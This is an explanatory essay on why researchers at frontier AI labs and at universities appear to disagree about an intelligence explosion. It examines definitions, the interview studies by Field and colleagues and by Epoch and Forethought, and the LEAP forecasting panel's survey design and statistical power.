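# Why researchers in frontier AI labs and in universities disagree about explosive AI progress

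## What is explosive AI progress, and who disagrees about it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. The idea dates from around 1960 but stayed speculative for decades because no machine could do much of an AI researcher's job. Today the companies that build the most capable models use them to write code and run experiments, and some researchers expect machines to do nearly all of that work within a few years.

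Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and reported an "epistemic divide", with those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. "Intelligence explosion" has meant several things, so readers need to know what the sceptics doubt to judge this finding.

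### From Good's machine to an automated workforce

The British statistician I. J. Good published the idea several times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the steps. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good wrote that medicine would make "giant strides every month".

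Good explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed the date would be 1978. He thought machine intelligence might reach a limit, but probably wouldn't. An editor of the volume raised a different doubt, that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

Later writers quote a passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones.

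The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished this argument from one about speed. Machines could become much faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse. In the speed argument, AI designers run on the computers they design and double the speed of those computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Chalmers points out that physical limits would cut the process short, but until then, a constant amount of work per improvement produces acceleration because the workers speed up too. He also mentions a "population explosion" in a footnote, meaning rapid growth in the number of artificial AI researchers.

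The current version of the argument depends largely on the size of the research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research and development (R&D), the research workforce in effect grows. That workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper focuses on software (data, algorithms, code and research methods) because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years.

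Their estimate of the workforce starts from OpenAI, which they think has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models produce). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, one human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between two million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate holds only if AI systems that match expert researchers need about as much computing power to run as current systems do. The 20 million would also be less than 20 million times as useful as one, because they would duplicate one another's work and compete for the same computers. Still, the loop can start with machines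 that only match human experts, whereas Good's argument needed a machine that surpassed everyone.

Definitions also differ on how fast "explosive" is. Chan and colleagues work through a case in which the pace of progress rises tenfold, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a definition in which AI develops more advanced AI "faster and better than the last time", capabilities grow exponentially, and past a certain point the process no longer needs people. Strictly, exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so a researcher could accept that capabilities will grow exponentially and still deny that years of progress will ever fit into months. Another researcher could expect progress to speed up that much with people still in charge.

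### Three claims that people run together

Within a few sentences, Good moved from a machine that designs machines to large medical advances every month. People still make the same jump, which combines three separate claims: that AI will automate most AI research, that this automation will make AI capabilities grow explosively, and that the economy will then grow explosively.

AI R&D automation means AI systems taking over the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Some of this has already happened. Chan and colleagues cite self-reported figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of R&D work that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues think AI is on track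 to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also list failures, such as GPT-6 failing some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete in hours or days. Someone who doubts their forecast may think that the remaining work, such as judging which ideas deserve an experiment, will stay with people for a long time.

Automating AI research is not enough by itself to make capabilities grow explosively. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a constant rate of progress has required more and more researchers, because the easy discoveries are made first. If AI research is like that, progress could slow even as the automated workforce grew enormously. Chan and colleagues think the evidence favours acceleration, but they call it preliminary. They add that shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation and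 training runs that last for months could all slow the feedback loop.

Some acceleration can come long before automation is complete. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after working with the company's internal data and staff for 11 weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, although Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants. A doubling is large but far short of compressing years of progress into months. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't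 verify much of the estimate.

Sceptics do not all deny the same claim. The economics blogger Noah Smith summarises several of their views in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on Noahpinion. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputes both automation and explosion. He argues that AI still automates only short chunks of the research process, and that diminishing returns will shrink the benefit of each gain in capability. In September 2026, before METR's report, he saw no sign of faster progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion but accept that progress has accelerated. They object that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

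Explosive economic growth is a separate claim. Chan and colleagues write that even generally superhuman AI systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and companies have to comply with regulation. AI could shorten the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture, distribute and administer it. Someone can reject explosive economic growth on these grounds without taking a position on AI capabilities. Some theoretical work does link the two. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which, under certain conditions, automated research labour and economic output both grow to infinity in finite time. They treat such infinities as a sign that the model no longer applies, since real research takes time and hardware speed is limited.

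### Who belongs to which group

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. Field and colleagues count only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as frontier labs. An academic researcher is a professor, postdoctoral fellow or doctoral student who works on AI at a university.

Many people work at neither a frontier lab nor a university. Of the 25 interviewees, four had left a frontier lab, two worked at other big technology companies, one had founded a startup and two worked at nonprofits. By the same definition, researchers at Microsoft and at Chinese AI companies do not work at frontier labs. Former lab staff are also hard to classify because they have seen the inside of a company and may still hold the views that took them there, but they no longer see its newest models.

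Some of the most prominent people in the public argument also belong to neither group. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes warnings from Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but spoke in a personal capacity. Kokotajlo now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. The article also notes that these people belong to a small circle and that many premises of their arguments remain hotly contested. Readers who follow the argument in the news learn rather little about what most lab employees or professors think.

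Affiliations also overlap. Anton Korinek, one of the 22 people who signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Thirteen of the 22 list a university, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and only three list a frontier lab. People who sign a paper about an intelligence explosion are not a representative sample of their professions, and a few of the 13 are not AI researchers. Still, the list rules out a simple split in which lab researchers believe in the idea and academics dismiss it. Academics have long been wary of the subject, though. Chalmers remarked in 2010 that it had been discussed largely outside universities, perhaps because it seemed so speculative.

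### A forecast as a product of steps

Chalmers set out the argument in premises so that a reader could see what an opponent has to deny. Forecasts benefit from the same treatment. The probability of an intelligence explosion is roughly the probability that AI fully automates AI R&D by some date, multiplied by the probability that progress then accelerates explosively. Here are four researchers with invented numbers:

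| Researcher | Full automation by the date | Explosion, if automation happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| D | 60% | 20% | 12% |

A's total is three times B's, but they agree completely about what automation would lead to and disagree only about whether it will arrive by the date. C and D give the same total but disagree on both questions. C doubts that AI will automate the research, while D expects it to but thinks diminishing returns will keep progress in check. If a lab demonstrated full automation beyond dispute, C's forecast would jump to 60%, while D's would rise only to 20%. A survey that asked only for the total would not show this disagreement.

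Because the probabilities multiply, a researcher half as confident as A at both steps gets 7.5%, a quarter of A's figure, without holding any extreme opinion. If A thinks explosive economic growth has a 40% chance of following an explosion of capabilities, A's probability for the whole chain is 12%.

The product is a simplification, because an explosion might begin while people still do part of the research. If A gives that a 5% chance in the 40% of cases without full automation, the total rises by two percentage points to 32%. The date matters more than this correction. B may think full automation is 20% likely by 2030 and 60% likely by 2040, and would then expect the same things as A, but later. Forecasters also date different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI R&D from AI that can do all digital tasks, and complains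 that people who discuss "timelines" are often talking about different things.

A reported gap between frontier labs and universities could therefore reflect several different disagreements, or none. The two groups may not differ once enough people in each have answered the same question. If they do, they may disagree about how soon AI will automate AI research, or about what happens afterwards. The difference could come from what lab researchers can see, from who chooses to work in a lab, or from the opinions that each workplace rewards.

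## What did interviews with 25 researchers find?

Field and colleagues report a divide between frontier labs and universities, based on 25 online interviews held in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered 14 core questions about how AI would speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and regulations mattered. The interviewer said that some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion and asked whether the participant did too, or was sceptical of parts of the idea. Participants also compared their expectations with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and eventually improve themselves faster than people can follow.

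Interviewees did not have to give a probability or a date. The definition of automated AI research was also loose, covering any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". The original definition, which Field and colleagues adapted, required a system that could replace any remote R&D worker at a leading company. They loosened it to avoid pushing people towards one picture of the future. As a result, someone who saw a clear path to a very good assistant would give the same answer as someone who saw a clear path to a company without human researchers.

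### Who took part

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 (about 14%) agreed. They found seven by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", then writing to authors who had built tools for AI-assisted research or argued for or against an explosion. Eight came from workshops on subjects such as AI for writing code, AI agents for science and models that improve without human supervision, held at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from MATS, which funded the study and pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. The interviewer asked participants to recommend people who had thought deeply about the subject, had a different angle or disagreed with them.

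All seven current lab employees were research scientists. The nine academics were three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students, one of them in a neighbouring field.

The first author read the transcripts and grouped the recurring themes alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would group them the same way. The team used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the interviewees into categories, such as those who saw a clear path to automated AI research and those who saw major obstacles. They gave Claude the anonymised transcripts one at a time and allowed it to answer "unsure".

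### Where the groups differed

Some participants thought that steady improvement of current methods would lead to automated AI research. Others thought that something fundamental was still missing and that people would have to discover it first. Field and colleagues could tell where 22 of the 25 stood on this question.

| Group | Interviewed | Placed on the question | Pattern of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
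| Current frontier lab staff | 7 | 6 | Mostly a clear path |
| Former frontier lab staff | 4 | 4 | Mixed |
| Academics | 9 | 7 | Spread out, with several naming major obstacles |
| Other industry and nonprofits | 5 | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

In the last row, researchers at big technology companies, a startup founder and nonprofit staff mostly named major obstacles, as several academics did. These are too few people to prove much, but their answers fit a split between the frontier labs and everyone else at least as well as a split between companies and universities.

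*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected the gains from scaling up AI systems to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Only seven participants in the study were current lab researchers, so at least five of those 12 worked elsewhere.

The groups also differed in how they talked about the subject at work. All the lab researchers said they regularly discussed AI improving itself within their labs and that these discussions were welcome. Academics often said they had given it little thought. One doctoral student said that a person who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. A lab researcher said that academics fear losing funding over the subject, but this is second-hand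 evidence about universities.

The same lab researcher said that colleagues who are not "believers in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) also join these discussions. How often a lab's researchers discuss an explosion therefore doesn't show what share of them expect one.

Several people did not fit the pattern for their group. One professor imagined AI running an enormous search over the choices that go into training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. Another professor, at a Chinese university, expected that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would remove them. The doctoral student whom Field and colleagues quote as a sceptic doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a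 year or two.

One researcher at a frontier lab thought the shift to self-improving AI was already happening and would stay gradual, and rejected the "all or nothing" picture in which somebody gets self-improvement working one day. A second lab researcher thought that AI development might become automated and turn out to be "not that big of a deal". A third suspected that data would limit how far self-improvement could go.

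### What the groups had in common

Seventeen participants described much the same sequence, in which AI first makes programmers faster, then handles parts of a research project while people choose the direction, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. Fifteen, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought AI could easily generate large numbers of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

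Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only 16 participants were not academics, so at least four of the 20 were academics. Eighteen people said this automation would make other AI risks worse by speeding everything up, and 17 worried that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Those who expressed little concern were mostly academics, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

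The 20 participants who considered this risk severe did not necessarily think it likely. Many participants had already published on AI-assisted research or attended workshops about it, and they were asked about risk after a long discussion of how AI might automate the field. In a survey of a broad sample of researchers, a smaller share would probably rank this risk near the top if they were asked to list their main worries about AI without being prompted about this one.

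Technical doubts about explosive growth were also common, appearing in 16 transcripts. At least seven of those 16 researchers worked outside universities, since only nine of the interviewees were academics. A single doubt was enough for a transcript to count, so the 16 may include people who thought an explosion fairly likely.

### Which step did the sceptics doubt?

The abstract describes academics as more sceptical of explosive growth, but the table compares the groups on a separate question, the path to automated AI research.

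Field later argued that interviewees accept that AI can improve AI development but disagree about whether the improvements will compound. But the most common reason Field reports for doubting a near-term explosion is that general intelligence may need a breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or research taste. People who give this reason doubt that AI can take over the research with current methods, which doesn't tell us what they think would happen if it did.

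The interviews therefore don't show who disagrees only about whether AI will automate the research and who disagrees about diminishing returns afterwards. They are fair evidence that these academics were more doubtful than these lab researchers about reaching automation, but considerably weaker evidence that the two groups disagreed about what would happen after that.

Without probabilities, the size of the gap is also unknown. Two people who both expected "major obstacles" could be decades apart, because one might mean a delay of three years and the other a delay of 50. People could also land in different categories despite both giving automation a 40% chance by 2035, if one of them talked more about the difficulties.

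### How the design could distort the gap

The groups are small enough for chance to matter. Field and colleagues classified the views of six current lab researchers and seven academics on the path to automation. Suppose five of the six and three of the seven saw a clear path. If affiliation made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 18% of the time. If all six lab researchers saw a clear path, the figure would be about 5%. These calculations make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they ignore how people came to be in the sample.

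About 86% of those invited did not take part, and their reasons may have depended on their opinions. Academics who don't take the subject seriously have little reason to spend an hour discussing it. For example, if 80 academics were invited and half of them saw a clear path to automation, acceptance rates of 15% in that half and 7.5% in the other would produce nine participants, six of whom saw a clear path. The interviews would then understate academic scepticism and make the gap between academics and lab researchers look too small. Field and colleagues don't say how many people they invited from each group, so readers can't compare response rates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did evaluate participation bias in their October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

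The way Field and colleagues recruited academics probably also makes the gap between labs and universities look smaller than it is. Two of the recruitment routes led to people who had written about self-improvement or who built AI systems for coding and science. A professor who works on medical imaging and never thinks about automated AI research had almost no chance of being invited. Such professors may be more doubtful than the ones who build these systems. But they may instead have no settled view, and then it would be wrong to call them sceptics.

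The way participants were recruited could also exaggerate the gap instead. The literature search also looked for critics of the intelligence explosion, and Field and colleagues say they deliberately included contrarian views. If those critics were mostly academics, the academic group would look more sceptical than universities are. Lab researchers recruited through MATS contacts may be unusually interested in AI safety, and people who work on safety often take rapid self-improvement seriously. Lab engineers who work on making chatbots cheaper to run may think about it much less.

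The coding could also exaggerate the disagreement. The first author had conducted interviews and knew where people worked. The paper's example prompt, which concerned whether companies would release their systems, also gave Claude each participant's type of employer with the transcript. The team adapted similar prompts for the other categories. If Claude associated lab researchers with confidence and academics with doubt, it could have interpreted ambiguous answers to fit. Having several people sort the transcripts again, with employers removed, would show whether this happened. But under the consent script, even the anonymised transcripts were to be deleted after the research, so that check may no longer be possible.

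A few of the counts depend on wording. The paper's figure on the path to automation covers 22 people, whereas Field's essay counts 21. One passage says that all but one participant acknowledged that autonomous improvement was possible, and another says that two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. The abstract reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep advanced systems internal, while the main text reports that half of the 20 who clearly answered did. These pairs may measure slightly different things, but in groups of six or seven, reclassifying one or two people can noticeably change the proportions.

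Differences by affiliation may also reflect seniority and location. More than half of the academics were doctoral students, whereas all the participants from frontier labs were research scientists. Participants from Germany and the United Kingdom contrasted the scepticism around them with attitudes in Silicon Valley. The professor at the Chinese university described AI companies in China as focused on applications and money, with little interest in explosive progress. If location explains much of the difference, a professor at Stanford might agree more with an OpenAI researcher than with a professor in Munich. Twenty-five interviews are too few to separate the effects of affiliation, seniority and location.

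Participants generally said their colleagues held similar views, and Field and colleagues take this as a sign that the interviews reflect wider positions within institutions. This is some evidence, but people often overestimate how much those around them agree with them. Field and colleagues wanted to collect the reasons people gave, including explanations of the divide in terms of culture and incentives, and interviews are well suited to that. The paper makes no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

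The interviews are also more than a year old. Since then, Field reports, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". That is far more than the seven lab employees interviewed, but people chose whether to sign, they agreed only that automation "could" be close, and there was no matching statement for a comparable group of academics. The statement confirms that concern about automation is widespread among lab employees, but it adds no evidence about how they compare with university researchers.

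### Two earlier interview studies

Earlier interviews suggest that lab researchers differ a great deal among themselves. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Three worked at a large industry lab or had recently left one. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one worked at a startup. Owen asked them to describe their daily work, predict how much of it AI would automate over the next five years, and judge some test tasks for AI systems.

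Two participants expected AI agents to write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their current work. Four expected steadily better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected only modest effects on research, and one of the eight considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that this limit was too low. The comparison is rough because one person's productivity is not the same as a company's pace of progress.

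All eight nevertheless agreed that coding and debugging would be automated first, before forming hypotheses and interpreting results. Owen showed them two tasks. One was to replace part of a language model with a more efficient version, retrain it and measure the result, and the other was to find a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight said that AI able to do such work would significantly automate AI R&D. The eight disagreed mainly about when such systems would arrive and whether partial automation would help much before then. Owen's questions therefore concern whether and when AI will automate research, and barely address whether an explosion would follow.

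In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies for the research nonprofit Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025). They told interviewees to assume full automation, with 30 AI copies replacing each employee at a company. The copies have the same skills as the employee but think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Its computing power for experiments keeps growing at the usual rate. The interviewers then asked how long the company would need to make advances that would otherwise take several years.

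| Researcher | Estimated time with full automation | Speed-up this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years of progress in 18 months | About 3 times |
| 3 | 60 years of progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years of progress in under 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years | 10 times at first, about 3 times over the longer period |
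| 5 | 3 years of progress in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 years | 3 times at first, 5 to 10 times over the longer period |

None of the researchers expected 900 times the labour to produce nearly 900 times the progress. Most named the time and computing power that experiments need as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queuing for computers, so more researchers would not help enormously. Others thought that AI researchers could get much more out of the same computers by avoiding subtle mistakes, stopping unpromising experiments early and testing more ideas at a small scale. But some methods work only in large models, which limits what small experiments can show.

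The answers also differ on whether progress would speed up or slow down over time. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take less than four months and the next seven years' worth to take about three more years, so progress would surge and then slow down. Researcher 5 expected the first three years' worth to take a year and the next seven to take at most another year, so progress would keep accelerating. Only Researcher 5's forecast resembles a self-reinforcing loop. The scenario didn't directly test such a loop, because it set the copies' skill at the level of the employees they replaced.

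These five people had all worked at leading AI companies, yet their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from less than twofold to twentyfold. Researcher 3's estimate would meet most definitions of an intelligence explosion, while researcher 1's would mean a valuable but ordinary increase in the pace of work. The study included no separate group of academics, so it can't show whether professors would give lower numbers. Field and colleagues included both groups but didn't ask for numerical estimates. Any future comparison would have to show that labs and universities clearly differ despite the wide spread within the labs.

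The spread may be wider among researchers in general. Forethought found its interviewees through professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect relatively fast AI progress over the next decade. Even Researcher 1's cautious estimate came from this group.

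## Do larger surveys show the same gap?

Some surveys have hundreds or thousands of respondents, many more than the interviews had. One that comes close to testing the gap is a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. It found little difference between AI industry staff and computer scientists, more than half of whom were professors. This does not necessarily contradict Field and colleagues, because most of the industry group worked outside the frontier labs and few of the questions had much to do with an intelligence explosion.

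### The panel and its four groups

The institute launched the panel, known as LEAP, in June 2025 and sends it five or six forecasting questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first three rounds. In total, 339 experts completed at least one round, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each. Experts can earn $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accuracy, so they have some reason to give their real expectations. The three rounds fell between June and November 2025 and overlapped with the interviews, so a change in AI between the two studies can't explain why they differ.

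| Group | Respondents | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors; the rest were early-career researchers or held other research posts |
| Industry | 76 | 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia; 56 others |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors; 14 others |
| Policy experts | 119 | Mostly staff of think tanks and research institutes |

Murphy and colleagues grouped people by their current main employer, which is the right choice for this question. A much-cited computer scientist who had moved to a lab therefore counted as industry. But only about a quarter of the 76 people in the industry group worked at the five named companies, which included Nvidia, a chip company that Field and colleagues did not count as a frontier lab. Another 21 worked for other large model developers or heavily funded AI companies, or had contributed to leading language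 models. The remaining 35 were included in other ways, such as through recommendations from other panellists.

Computer scientists are also a wider group than university researchers. Some of the 35 who were not professors worked at research institutions outside universities.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the four groups on every forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. There were 68 such forecasts, because many questions covered several years or asked for low, middle and high estimates. Four groups make six pairs, so the institute ran 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance if the groups held the same views. The excess is small, and it is hard to interpret because the same people gave many closely related answers.

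The institute concluded that the results cast doubt on the common belief that AI company employees are more optimistic about fast progress than other experts. This is fair for the industry group as a whole, but only 68 of the 408 comparisons were between industry and computer scientists, and none of those separated the frontier labs from the rest of industry.

The experts did disagree with one another. In 2025, they were asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them gave a probability of at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Across the questions that asked people to state their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation to differences between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which of the four groups an expert belonged to did little to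 help predict their forecast.

### Why a real gap could go unseen

If 60% of the 20 employees of the five companies and 40% of the 41 professors answered yes to a yes-or-no question, that 20-point gap would still be compatible with no difference between the groups. When about half of each group says yes, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/20 + 0.25/41), or 13.6 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 27 points.

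Such a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap were at least about 38 points. To have the same chance of detecting a 20-point gap, a survey would need nearly 100 people in each group. For a 10-point gap, it would need nearly 400 in each.

The institute compared larger groups than these, and with 76 people on each side the margin falls to about 16 points. But the larger industry group dilutes any difference that is specific to the labs. If the 20 lab employees were 20 points more likely than professors to say yes, and everyone else in both groups answered as the professors did, industry as a whole would differ from computer scientists by only about five points, which a test with a 16-point margin would usually miss. LEAP mostly collects numerical forecasts, which carry more information than a yes or a no, so its actual tests may be somewhat more sensitive.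 But the number of people who answered any single round was lower than the totals, since the number of experts fell by 23% between the first round and the second.

Lab staff were also less willing to take part. The ten companies whose models took the most computing power to train employed 18% of the people invited but 8% of the respondents. To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the lab staff who responded, which raised their share to 16% and barely changed the main results. But weighting can't recover the opinions of people who declined, and the tests for differences between groups used the unweighted answers.

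The panel also attracted people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about advanced AI. They made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Giving their answers less weight did not meaningfully change the overall forecasts. But if they joined from all four groups, a shared outlook could still make the groups look more alike than the professions they represent really are.

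### What the panel had to predict

The questions used in the comparison included scores on a mathematics benchmark, driverless taxis, drug discovery, electricity use, investment and AI companions. None directly addressed whether AI would take over AI research or what would follow if it did, so two researchers could agree about taxis in 2030 and still disagree completely on those points.

Anyone who expected years of AI progress to fit into a few months before 2030 should have predicted very high scores in mathematics, and probably faster progress in several other areas. If most of the industry group had expected such rapid progress and most computer scientists had not, the institute would still probably have seen the difference in their answers. The results are much less informative about someone who expects an explosion in 2033, because most of the questions covered only the period up to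 2030.

In a question that dealt more directly with explosive AI progress, the institute described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, do years of research in days or weeks, outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer on its own. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario 28%.

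Those figures were not quite probabilities. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. Bouchard explained that a predicted share of votes doesn't tell you how likely someone thinks an outcome is.

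Two forecasters could both answer 23% while expecting quite different things. One might think that the rapid scenario has a 23% chance of coming true, and that the panel will be unanimous either way. Averaged over the possible futures, the rapid scenario then gets 23% of the votes, but its single most likely share is zero. The other might feel sure that AI will end up between the scenarios and that 23% of panellists will call the result rapid.

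Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended the conversion into probabilities. Paying people for accurate forecasts requires a way to decide who was right, and a later vote by the panel provides one. By early December 2025, after further criticism from Bouchard and the blogger titotal, the institute had reworded the result. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to say that the state of AI best matches the rapid scenario.

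Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The question had no option for stagnation, and Bouchard thought such a high minimum might raise people's expectations. Murphy replied that anyone who expected less progress could choose the slow scenario as the closest match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached it. The question had only one version, so nobody can tell how much the framing mattered. The groups saw the same wording, though, so the dispute casts more doubt on the 23% figure than on the comparison between them.

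### Leaders are not staff

Murphy and colleagues did find a wide gap between their panel and the people who run the labs. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence during Donald Trump's second term. In August 2025 Elon Musk of xAI endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030.

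Murphy and colleagues sum up the leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that such AI might come in five to ten years, possibly towards the lower end. The leaders were also predicting different things, and most gave no probabilities.

Public statements by a few chief executives don't show what thousands of lab employees think. Citing them as evidence of a gap between labs and universities means comparing lab leaders with typical university researchers. The panel does include 20 lab employees, but their answers are combined with those of 56 other people from industry, so readers can't tell whether they agree with their leaders or with the professors.

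### Later rounds on AI research and timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its fourth survey round, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, around the idea that AI-driven research could cause an explosion of capabilities. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists predicted measures that could show signs of one: scores on a hard programming test, the value of AI companies per employee, the hiring of junior staff and the growth of data centres.

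If AI did nearly all the research at an AI company, the company could become far more valuable without hiring. The median expert expected the value per employee at top AI companies to rise about 40%, from $14.2 million in 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030. On the programming test, the median forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%, a score that an OpenAI model reached soon after the round closed. Someone who expected AI to do nearly all the research before 2030 would probably have given higher forecasts. The forecasts are indirect evidence, though. Share prices also depend on competition and on whether they already reflect expected growth, and some panellists attributed the high valuations to a bubble.

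The eighth round, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the round's strict definition. A commercially available system had to outperform a very good (90th-percentile) professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

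The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of that agreement by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these medians suggests overall probabilities of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, but these are rough estimates because the median forecaster may not be the same person on both questions.

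Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests, answered similarly but put the middle date at 2047. They expected faster progress in programming than the experts did. The median superforecaster predicted that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert said 2030.

These dates are far from what the lab leaders expected, but they aren't enough to tell what the panel thinks about an explosion, because AI could automate AI research well before it outperformed lawyers, teachers and accountants at almost everything they do. On average, the experts also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture.

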